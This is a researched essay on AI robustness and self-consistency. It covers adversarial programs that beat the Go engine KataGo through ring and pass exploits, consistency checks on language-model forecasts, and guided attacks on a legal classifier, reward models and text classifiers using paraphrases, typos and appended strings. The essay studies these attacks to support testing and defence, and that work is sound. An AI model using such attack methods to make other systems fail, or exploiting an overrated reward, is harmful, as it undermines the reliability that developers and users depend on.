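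The new adversary first places a small clump of stones in one quarter of the board, where they would normally be judged already lost. KataGo surrounds the clump with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary places stones around the outside of the ring. Any experienced player would notice that the ring was running short of liberties and would connect it to safety or capture some of the stones around it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary then captures the ring and gains enough territory to win the game.

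In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. Until move 189, it could have saved its ring of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network has trouble detecting where a loop of stones ends. If information about liberties passes from stone to stone around the ring and back to its start, the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. It would then evaluate the ring as very safe even when it isn't. Such rings are rare in ordinary games.

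The table gives the results against KataGo without the extra rule about passing. The last column is a standard binomial calculation from the number of games.

| KataGo's look-ahead steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

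Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 steps. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The samples in the last two rows, 50 games each, are too small to show a decline between them, but they show that the attack still usually works against more look-ahead than most people could run.

Training this adversary took about 2,200 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. KataGo's training took at least 15,900, so the paper gives the adversary's computation as 14% of KataGo's. Much of that computation went on the last stages of the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games at 4,096 steps.

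That is a large search, but it only has to be done once. A strong Go player on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public server, and won again after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other top engines. The adversary itself did much worse against engines it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program.

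KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness in that time. Those years of ordinary use were a very large sample, though not a random one, and they had not shown that anyone could force such positions at will.

### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

DeepMind researchers had worked on the same idea independently. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, started from a quantity in game theory called exploitability. If v* is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play, and v(π, b) is the result of a strategy π against the opponent b that is worst for it, then the exploitability of π is

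v* − v(π, b).

Finding b exactly would require searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go. The researchers instead trained a program to approximate b. The program also searches, drawing the target's replies from the target's own network.

Exploitability has the same drawback as the mere existence of a violation. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is, by this definition, as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore propose measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the target, which is one way to measure how much search it takes to find a failure.

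Their target was a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent beat the copy in 90% of Go games when the copy used no look-ahead and in 65% when it used 800 steps. The copy's strength is hard to judge because it has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other players whose strength is better known, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. This result alone would not settle whether a clearly superhuman engine can have such a weakness, but it shows that the method works on an engine other than KataGo.

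Timbers and colleagues also tested the method in games where they could compute exploitability exactly. In two small games, it found between 86% and nearly all of the exploitability. In a larger poker game, against a simple program that always calls, it found only 69%, while a simpler method designed for poker found almost all of it. A target's losses to a trained adversary are therefore only a lower bound on how badly it can lose.

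### From 99% to a certain loss

To find a contradiction, we have to compare the target's estimates from one turn to the next, because losing a game is not in itself a contradiction.

Let V(s) be the true value to the target of a position s in which it is the target's turn, assuming best play by both sides. The target chooses the move a that is best for it, and the opponent answers with the reply b that is worst for the target, so

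V(s) = maxₐ min_b V(s, a, b),

where V(s, a, b) is the value after both moves. If the target plays its best move, even the strongest reply leaves the value at V(s), and a weaker reply can only raise it. Between one of the target's turns and the next, the value cannot fall. An engine whose evaluations were perfect, and which played the moves it rated best, would therefore never have an estimate that dropped. This is the recommended-move check from chess, applied to a whole game.

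Against the ring exploit, KataGo's estimates fail this check badly. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then dropped suddenly to near zero, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung back and forth several times first. The adversary's estimates for the same games were less confident and changed much more slowly.

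KataGo's network, however, learns to predict who won the games KataGo played against itself, not the value of a position under best play. An estimate of 99% therefore means roughly that KataGo, playing itself from that position, would win 99 games in 100 and lose the other. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. According to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, his estimated chance of winning the first game briefly passed 99% before he made a serious mistake in one corner and lost. His loss doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because Shin doesn't play exactly as KataGo would and even a 99% favorite sometimes loses.

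The adversary's wins are different because it can repeat them. If KataGo's estimate fairly predicted how its own play would do against any opponent, no opponent could win 973 games out of 1,000 from positions like these, least of all one that loses to beginners. As a judgement of the position, the estimate is wrong at some point in nearly every one of these games. It may still be accurate as a prediction of KataGo against KataGo, since a second copy would probably overlook the ring as well. But people who analyse their games with KataGo take the estimate as a judgement of the position, and KataGo's own search uses it the same way when it compares moves.

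As in the chess check, the collapse alone does not show where the mistake lies. Before move 189 in the game described above, KataGo could have won, so a high estimate was defensible. Its next move gave up the win, but the estimate stayed high, so both the move and the later estimate were probably wrong.

The pass exploit is a simpler case, with only one move between the two values. KataGo passes when it estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5%, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with a loss for KataGo.

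Wang and colleagues also produced contradictions without playing a game. They took positions containing a closed ring and recoloured or moved one or two stones to open it. They chose changes that kept everything important the same, including which groups were safe, who was ahead and what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the closed and open rings dramatically differently. The test covered only a few hand-picked positions and used the networks without look-ahead, so it doesn't give a violation rate. It does connect the lost games to a specific shape on the board, because opening the ring was the only change likely to have affected the evaluations.

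### Stronger versions with other weaknesses

Wang and colleagues' results do not support the idea that training only removes weaknesses. If it did, every failure of a late version would also be a failure of the earlier ones, and a developer could test a new version by replaying old failures.

Wang and colleagues tested adversaries against three versions of KataGo: a very early one, with less than half a percent of the training steps completed, a middle one, and the strongest. An attack that worked on the strongest version also worked well on the middle one, but not on the early one. At the start of the adversary's training curriculum, when it was beating the early version, its attack did poorly against the two later ones. The researchers infer that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

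The tests transferred ways of playing, not single positions, so they don't show that the early version judges any particular position better. When the team's expert looked at sample games, he did not think the early version understood the dangerous positions any better. It made many defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The early version may misjudge the same positions but not reach them, or not be punished there. That possibility matters to someone who wants a list of misjudged positions, but not to someone who wants to win games.

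The rule against early passing gives cleaner evidence that a repair can create a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which the side that moves first loses its group. Normally both players leave the standoff alone and pass at the end of the game. The patched KataGo could not pass in this situation, so it had to play a stone that destroyed its own group. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched version, but it lost to the version without the patch.

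Training also eliminated some failures. The middle version, playing without look-ahead, lost every game to a program that picked legal moves at random. None of the crude programs that Wang and colleagues tried won even half its games against the strongest version, and hardly any won a game when that version used four look-ahead steps.

### Patching a known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring under attack. Within months, the original adversary could hardly beat KataGo. It won none of 400 games against a patched network that used some look-ahead.

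By the rule of three, 400 losses in a row mean that this adversary's true win rate is at most about 0.75%. That limit doesn't apply to an adversary that has trained against the patched network. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against it for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board.

Attackers kept finding new variants as developers added examples. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), whose team included several people from the first project, describes attacks on two later versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024. One adversary, which did not use rings, set up a position where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo could then take one back only by repeating an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones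 that had seemed dead survived.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the ring problem comes from the type of network. The well-known Go engines use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches and so might struggle with a large loop. The team trained an engine that instead uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough look-ahead, it played at roughly the level of top human players. A retrained ring adversary still beat it, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

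| Target | Adversary | Look-ahead steps | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, patched, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, patched, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, patched, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, patched, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
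| KataGo, patched, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision-transformer engine | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project. The rows do not form a trend over time. The attackers trained some adversaries more than others, so a higher number may reflect a weaker target or an adversary with more training. In each case in the table, a network's resistance to every attack its developers knew about was a poor guide to how it would do against the next one.

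### What look-ahead and patching achieved

More look-ahead lowered the attack's win rate by more than half wherever the table has two rows for the same attack. Wang and colleagues also retested KataGo on ten positions in which it had made the losing move with 1,600 steps. With 500,000 steps, it chose a correct move in eight of them.

Part of this gain disappears when the adversary trains against a target with more look-ahead. KataGo's search has to reach the capture to foresee the loss of its ring. In 25 games won by an adversary trained only up to 256 steps of KataGo's look-ahead, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For the final adversary, playing against ten million steps, the average was 8.4. The expert also found the positions in the final adversary's games more complicated, which leaves more lines for a search to examine. Wang and colleagues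 picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million steps per move and let it search each for a billion steps. It still chose a losing move every time.

Patching increased the compute needed for an attack. Extrapolating by eye from their training curve, Wang and colleagues guess that an adversary might need around 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the patched network of May 2023 at 4,096 steps. An adversary needed about 1,200 GPU-days to reach a slightly higher win rate against the unpatched network. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make an attack impractical.

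The most thorough defence so far partly fits this pattern. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. A fresh adversary trained with less than 5% of the target's training computation then won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. That result alone would have made 4,096 steps look nearly safe. But the adversary from the final round, which used 26% of the target's computation, over five times as much as the fresh one, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps.

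These results are from 2023 and 2024. The KataGo project released a new major version of its software in April 2025 and has continued to train networks. The latest published attacks appear to target the May 2024 network, so it is unclear how current networks would fare against a newly trained adversary.

Go engines are clearly superhuman in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the best player in the world, said before his match in July 2026 that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he studied KataGo for months and won the series 2–1 with a two-stone head start, but was still not confident that he could do so consistently. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and built up territory, which is sound Go and unlike the ring attack. An expert who knew the ring attack had beaten an earlier KataGo bot even after giving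 it a nine-stone head start.

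## Do stronger language models contradict themselves less often on ordinary questions?

Stronger models contradict themselves less often on most kinds of question, and sometimes much less often. Fluri and colleagues already saw this in 2023 when they compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it put both through four different checks. GPT-4 did not improve equally on all of them.

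### Four checks on forecasts

The models had to forecast events whose outcomes nobody knew yet.

- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. One pair asked whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether they will hold half or fewer.
- Paraphrase: four wordings of one question must get the same forecast. One question was whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035.
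- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre record cannot get slower, so a forecast for 2040 cannot be a longer time than the forecast for 2028.
- Bayes' rule: for any two events, P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives A a 20% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens. It has then put the chance of both at 10%. If it also gives B a 40% chance, and A a 50% chance if B happens, it has put the same chance at 20%.

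Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if its severity was above 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For negation, a severity of 0.2 corresponds to a guaranteed loss of 20 cents on a pair of $1 bets. A forecaster who gives 60% to both an event and its opposite should accept 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and the same price for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who buys both bets pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens.

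The threshold is easier to cross on the Bayes check. Its severity is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong. GPT-4's rate of 58.8% is about five times its rate on negation, but that doesn't necessarily make it five times worse at Bayes' rule. The two models can be compared on the same check, where GPT-4 did better by only five sets out of 51. Fluri and colleagues take this to suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures in much better models. With so few sets, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 had improved a little on this check or not at all.

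Some of these violations could be random. OpenAI's models sometimes answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove chance from the choice of words. Fluri and colleagues reduced this noise by asking each question several times and taking the median forecast. As a control, they repeated the paraphrase check with four identical copies of each question instead of four wordings. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. Higher temperatures would have made the comparison harder to interpret. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn that higher temperatures can inflate inconsistency by making a model use words it would normally avoid.

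How often a model contradicts itself depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then made each suspect's criminal record clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Such errors are far rarer than the same model's violations on forecasts. Fluri and colleagues think this is because a few simple facts describe each suspect, so the model can apply a simple rule, though it may still be a bad one.

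### Improving one check at a time

Fluri and colleagues then tried to make the models more consistent by changing their instructions. For the negation check, they told the model to write down the opposite question first and answer the two together. The model then works through the same two questions whichever one it receives, so its answers should agree more often. The table shows the share of strong violations before and after this change.

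| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% → 37.1% | 10.9% → 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% → 41.3% | 12.5% → 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% → 51.0% | 58.8% → 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated GPT-4's strong negation violations, while its violations of the paraphrase and Bayes checks rose. The rises were small in absolute terms, at five questions out of 104 and five sets out of 51. Fluri and colleagues describe the paraphrase result as slightly worse and the Bayes result as not significantly changed. GPT-3.5-turbo's Bayes violations fell. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fixing one check worsens others, and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't improve them, since GPT-4 became much more consistent on the check the instruction targeted but no more consistent on the other two.

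Telling the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering didn't help, even on the paraphrase check, where it should have. GPT-4's violation rate on that check rose from 12.5% to 14.4%. The models often produced different "standard" forms for different wordings of the same question.

Developers can only test and train against a finite list of checks. Tuning a model on that list will probably lower its published violation rate, but the drop may come from something as narrow as the trick with opposite questions, which makes two prompts look alike without making the model's beliefs about the future more coherent. Novikova and colleagues have a similar worry about training. They found few methods that raise consistency, and they think most of those only treat the symptoms.

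A better estimate of how consistency changes with capability requires more than two models, none of them tuned for the consistency check being used.

### From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions. Six belong to the open-weight Qwen 3 family, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each of these six can answer directly or use a reasoning mode that writes out a long chain of thought first, so the comparison can separate the effects of size and reasoning.

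The questions came from four public benchmarks. GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and MATH-500 has harder math problems. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and SimpleQA asks for short facts, most of which these models don't know. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote several paraphrases of each question, and software discarded any that were too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning. Faghih and colleagues switched off random sampling, so differences between answers should come from the wording.

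They label each answer as correct, incorrect or (for the factual questions) not attempted. Their main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. Each cell below gives the rate without reasoning, then with it.

| Qwen 3 model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
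| 0.6B | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 9.1% / 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 21.8% / 13.7% |
| 4B | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| 8B | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 16.3% / 20.2% |
| 14B | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 16.3% / 19.2% |
| 32B | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 15.0% / 20.5% |

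On mathematics questions, the rate falls steeply as models get larger and falls again with reasoning, although models with 4 billion parameters already achieve most of the gain from size. The rate falls more slowly on questions about popular misconceptions. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, the mismatch rate dropped from 12.7% to 3.1% on GSM8K, from 17.2% to 4.9% on MATH-500 and from 16.5% to 9.1% on TruthfulQA.

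The SimpleQA column has no such trend. Without reasoning, the smallest model had the lowest rate of all, because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. With reasoning, it attempted most of them and its rate tripled. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning made the model decline more often and raised its mismatch rate from 15.0% to 20.5%. Faghih and colleagues report that size and reasoning both improve consistency, which is true of the average over the four benchmarks but hides this exception. (The two modes did not face exactly the same questions, because the researchers dropped those on which their automatic graders disagreed.)

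Many of the SimpleQA mismatches are switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which do not violate a consistency check. The 32B model with reasoning was correct on 3.8% of the original questions, and its majority answer was correct on 2.9%, so at least two-thirds of its mismatches must be of this kind. The labels also miss real contradictions. If a model names one wrong city and then another, both answers count as "incorrect" and the pair counts as a match. This helps explain why GPT-4.1-mini had a mismatch rate of 6.9% on SimpleQA, half that of GPT-4.1, while answering 80% of the original questions wrongly.

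The available tests of what a model knows are themselves unstable, so a developer who uses them to make a model answer only when it knows may not avoid such cases. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) applied six of these tests to Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One test uses the model's stated confidence, and another checks whether the model picks "none of the above" when that option is added to a multiple-choice question. Zhao and colleagues then added typos or extra spaces, or shuffled the options, and checked whether each test still gave the same result. Consistency didn't reliably rise with model size. The "none of the above" test was most consistent on the 3-billion-parameter model and less consistent on the largest. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tests rather than the models, so the result doesn't show that larger models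 give less consistent answers. But a filter built on one of these tests won't necessarily become more dependable when the model gets bigger.

### How much of the gain is accuracy?

The rate falls most on the benchmarks where the models become much more accurate, and part of that link is pure arithmetic. If a question has only one right answer, two correct answers to it cannot contradict each other. Every contradiction therefore needs at least one error. If each answer is correct with probability a, each is wrong with probability 1 − a, and the chance that at least one of the two is wrong cannot exceed the sum of those chances. So

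contradiction rate ≤ 2(1 − a).

If a model is 99% accurate on each of two wordings of a set of questions, its answers can contradict each other on at most 2% of the questions, even if nobody has tried to make it consistent. This limit holds whether or not the errors on the two wordings are related, as long as both wordings ask the same thing.

The actual rate can be anywhere from zero up to this limit. It is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer to both wordings whenever it makes an error, and it reaches the limit if the model never gets both wordings wrong. So a model could in principle become more consistent without becoming more accurate, or the reverse.

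Faghih and colleagues' data can be used to test how much of a model's consistency comes from its accuracy. For the mathematics problems, they also compared the models' numerical answers, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They report the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a problem get different numbers. The table compares that chance for GSM8K with the limit, which follows from each model's average accuracy over all the wordings.

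| Model | Accuracy | Limit, 2(1 − a) | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 58.3% | 83% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, reasoning | 78.4% | 43% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 77.4% | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 45% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 29% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 88.9% | 22% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 90.5% | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 21% | 10% |

The observed rate is close to half the limit in every row. The same holds for all 20 models and modes that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K, where the ratio stays between about 45% and 53%. Three models in the table have an accuracy of 77% or 78%, and they contradict themselves at almost the same rate, even though one is a tiny reasoning model, one is nearly three times its size and doesn't reason, and one comes from a different company. On MATH-500 the ratio is usually lower and more scattered, between about 26%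 and 58%, but it doesn't fall steadily with model size there either.

On these problems, better models contradict themselves less because they make fewer errors. Their remaining errors are about as likely to produce a contradiction as those of a model fifty times smaller. The figures show no evidence that size or reasoning improves consistency apart from reducing errors.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different data in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions. The versions differed in wording, the number of worked examples, the temperature, and whether the prompt contained odd spacing or strings of random characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 outputs matched. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy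 explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the easiest dataset, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered all 24 versions the same way for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

They point out that this is far above chance. If a model were right on each version independently with probability a, it would be right on all 24 with probability a²⁴, which is only 33% to 54% for the film reviews. This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that errors fall at random, and a model that gets the same few difficult reviews wrong each time will score well above it. The comparison shows that errors cluster on particular questions, as they would for nearly any model.

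Higher accuracy seems to be only part of the reason stronger models contradict themselves less often. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be chance.

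The supporting data also include a model that was consistent but almost always wrong. On FinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial tables, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4%, the lowest of 14 models, but had the highest robustness score. The robustness score measures how little a model's marks vary between versions of a question, so a model that gets nearly every version wrong receives a high one.

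Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring consistency, because it will improve on its own as models master each task. This advice is reasonable where people can measure accuracy directly and users' wording varies in harmless ways, but it does not cover inputs chosen to make a model fail. They did not test closed models or strong attacks, and they say their conclusions may not extend to either.

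### Small rates and many wordings

As models approach perfect accuracy, flaws in the test account for a larger share of their apparent contradictions. When people checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases, they agreed with the software's verdict on about 92% of them, so some of the "equivalent" wordings probably changed the problem. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while the smallest Qwen model's rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases therefore have little effect on a weak model's results, but they may cause a third to a half of a strong model's apparent contradictions.

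A model that rarely contradicts itself between two wordings of a question can do so much more often across many wordings. By the same argument, the limit for k wordings is k(1 − a). At 99% accuracy, a model asked each question in 24 ways could contradict itself on as many as 24% of the questions. The effect was milder on the film reviews, where models that were right about 97% of the time still gave at least one deviating answer on 6% to 19% of the reviews.

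Faghih and colleagues' figures for whole questions are harder to use because they conflict. In one place GPT-4.1 answers 70.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly under every wording, and in another 87.2%. The higher figure is inconsistent with the 8% overall disagreement between labels that they report. It would leave at most 12.8% of the problems with both correct and incorrect answers, and two random wordings of such a problem get different labels at most half the time, which caps the overall disagreement at 6.4%. If the lower figure is correct, GPT-4.1 got 30% of these school-level problems wrong in at least one wording, even though it solved 94% of them as originally written.

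None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 is the newest closed model whose answers Faghih and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 appears only as a judge of paraphrases. The 2(1 − a) limit still applies to newer models, so their contradiction rates must be low on any benchmark where they get nearly every answer right. The limit is much less reassuring about questions that nobody can grade, such as a forecast, because a 40% chance of some event in 2035 is neither right nor wrong by itself. Such questions have no accuracy figure to put into the formula, and a model's accuracy on school mathematics can't be used instead.

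## What happens when inputs are chosen to make a language model fail?

A test with random inputs can miss contradictions that a slightly better-informed test finds almost at once. Fluri and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same legal classifier and got very different results.

### One reworded fact, chosen in two ways

The classifier reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the human rights convention was breached. It is built on BERT, a small, older language model, and was right on 81.6% of the test cases. Fluri and colleagues took 500 cases and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time, leaving the others unchanged. They then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, so the rewording should not change the predicted verdict.

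The first experiment tested each case 30 times, using ten randomly chosen facts with three paraphrases each. The classifier was very consistent, changing its verdict only in some cases where its initial estimate of the probability of a breach was close to 50%.

In the second experiment, the researchers used the network's attention weights to find the fact that counted most in each prediction, then reworded it. With only three tests per case, the classifier reversed half of its "no breach" verdicts and 7% of its "breach" verdicts.

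The 50% applies to "no breach" verdicts, which are the smaller group. The classifier's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it predicts a breach in about three-quarters of cases. If the 500 cases resemble the full test set, about 60 of roughly 125 "no breach" verdicts flipped, along with about 25 of the other 375 verdicts. In total, around 17% of verdicts flipped, still far more than expected from the random test.

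The two tests give different results because a random test uses most of its paraphrases on facts with little weight, and rewording those facts cannot change the verdict much. The guided test needs only one run of the classifier to find the fact worth rewording, but it also needs access to the network's internals. The experiment used one small, old classifier, so it cannot show whether the gap between the two tests widens or narrows as models improve.

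Fluri and colleagues randomly altered suspects' records in a bail test and found mostly mild contradictions. Only ten of GPT-3.5-turbo's 78 inconsistent decisions switched between yes and no. In the others, one of the two answers was "undecided".

### Reward models under attack

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers train the chatbot to get higher scores. This training works somewhat like a guided search, because it reinforces any kind of reply that the reward model overrates.

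Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, attacked four reward models, from a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Given two replies, each model had to give the higher score to the one people preferred. The attacks made small changes to the replies, such as misspelling a word or swapping in a synonym. The simplest attack kept a change only if it lowered the preferred reply's score or raised the other's, and stopped when the ranking reversed. If the changes preserve the meaning of the replies, such a reversal is a contradiction.

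The larger the model, the better it held up, but every model became less accurate as the changes accumulated. This happened on all four datasets, which covered question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases.

Size may not fully explain that ordering. The 7-billion-parameter model already ranked more pairs correctly on unaltered replies, 75.3% against 70.2% for the smallest model, which could account for part of its lead under attack. The models also come from different families with different training data. And some synonym swaps change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the new ranking may be justified.

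Shen and colleagues also reduced a reward model's accuracy to near chance without searching against it. They paired instructions that look alike but need different replies, such as a question about the primary colours in additive colour models and one about subtractive models. The 7-billion-parameter models ranked 75.6% of ordinary pairs correctly, but they preferred the reply that matched the instruction in only 53.6% of these harder cases. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored about 83%.

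Adding such pairs to the training data raised the score on the hard cases from 53.6% to 64.2%, but the score on ordinary pairs only from 75.6% to 76.6%. A developer watching only the ordinary score would hardly have noticed the weakness or the improvement.

### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used a method between random sampling and guided search. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark, revised them by hand, and gave each model the original and all ten paraphrases. They did not tailor the wordings to any particular model, but they recorded each model's worst result, so in effect they searched a very small set completely.

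They scored each reply by the estimated probability that it beats a reply from GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives the average over all wordings and the average for the worst wording of each request. The last column is the ratio of these two averages.

| Model | All wordings | Worst wording | Worst as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 19.5% | 5.4% | 28% |
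| Llama 2, 13B | 24.0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 29.2% | 9.4% | 32% |
| Gemma 1.1, 2B | 15.3% | 4.4% | 29% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 28% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust, because their scores vary at least as much between wordings. That is true when the variation is measured in percentage points, but in the Gemma family the worst score doubled along with the average, so the ratio between them barely changed. Llama 2 shows the clearest difference in the table between average and worst scores. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, its average score rose while its score on the worst wordings fell slightly.

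Using the lowest score also exaggerates the effect of wording. If replies or the judge's scores vary for any other reason, the lowest of eleven scores will be below the average even when the wording makes no difference.

The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. All three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models did for 13%. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven, three models would agree about 0.8% of the time and two models about 9%, so the observed overlap is not far above chance. A tester therefore cannot assume that the worst wordings found for one model will also be the worst for another.

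Cao and colleagues also failed to predict the worst wording from a model's internal activations or from the probability the model assigned to the wording. The tester had to try the wordings, whereas the legal classifier's attention weights had directly revealed a weak spot. A low score is also not a contradiction, because a good reply and a poor reply to the same request can agree with each other.

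### Larger models and harder searches

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied both model size and search effort, which makes it possible to see how the two interact. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, or deciding which of two words is longer.

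The attacker could add a short string to the input. One attack tried random strings until the model failed or the search reached its limit. A second used the model's internals to improve a string step by step, and a third built up several candidate strings, keeping the most promising ones. An attack succeeded if the model classified the original input correctly but the altered one incorrectly.

The table compares the smallest and largest Pythia models on ordinary inputs and under the attack that used their internals. The error rates come from each model's least accurate training run.

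| Task | Ordinary error, smallest → largest | How size affected attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.9% → 4.5% | Fell from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Spam | 2.0% → 1.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Word length | 12.4% → 4.0% | No apparent benefit |

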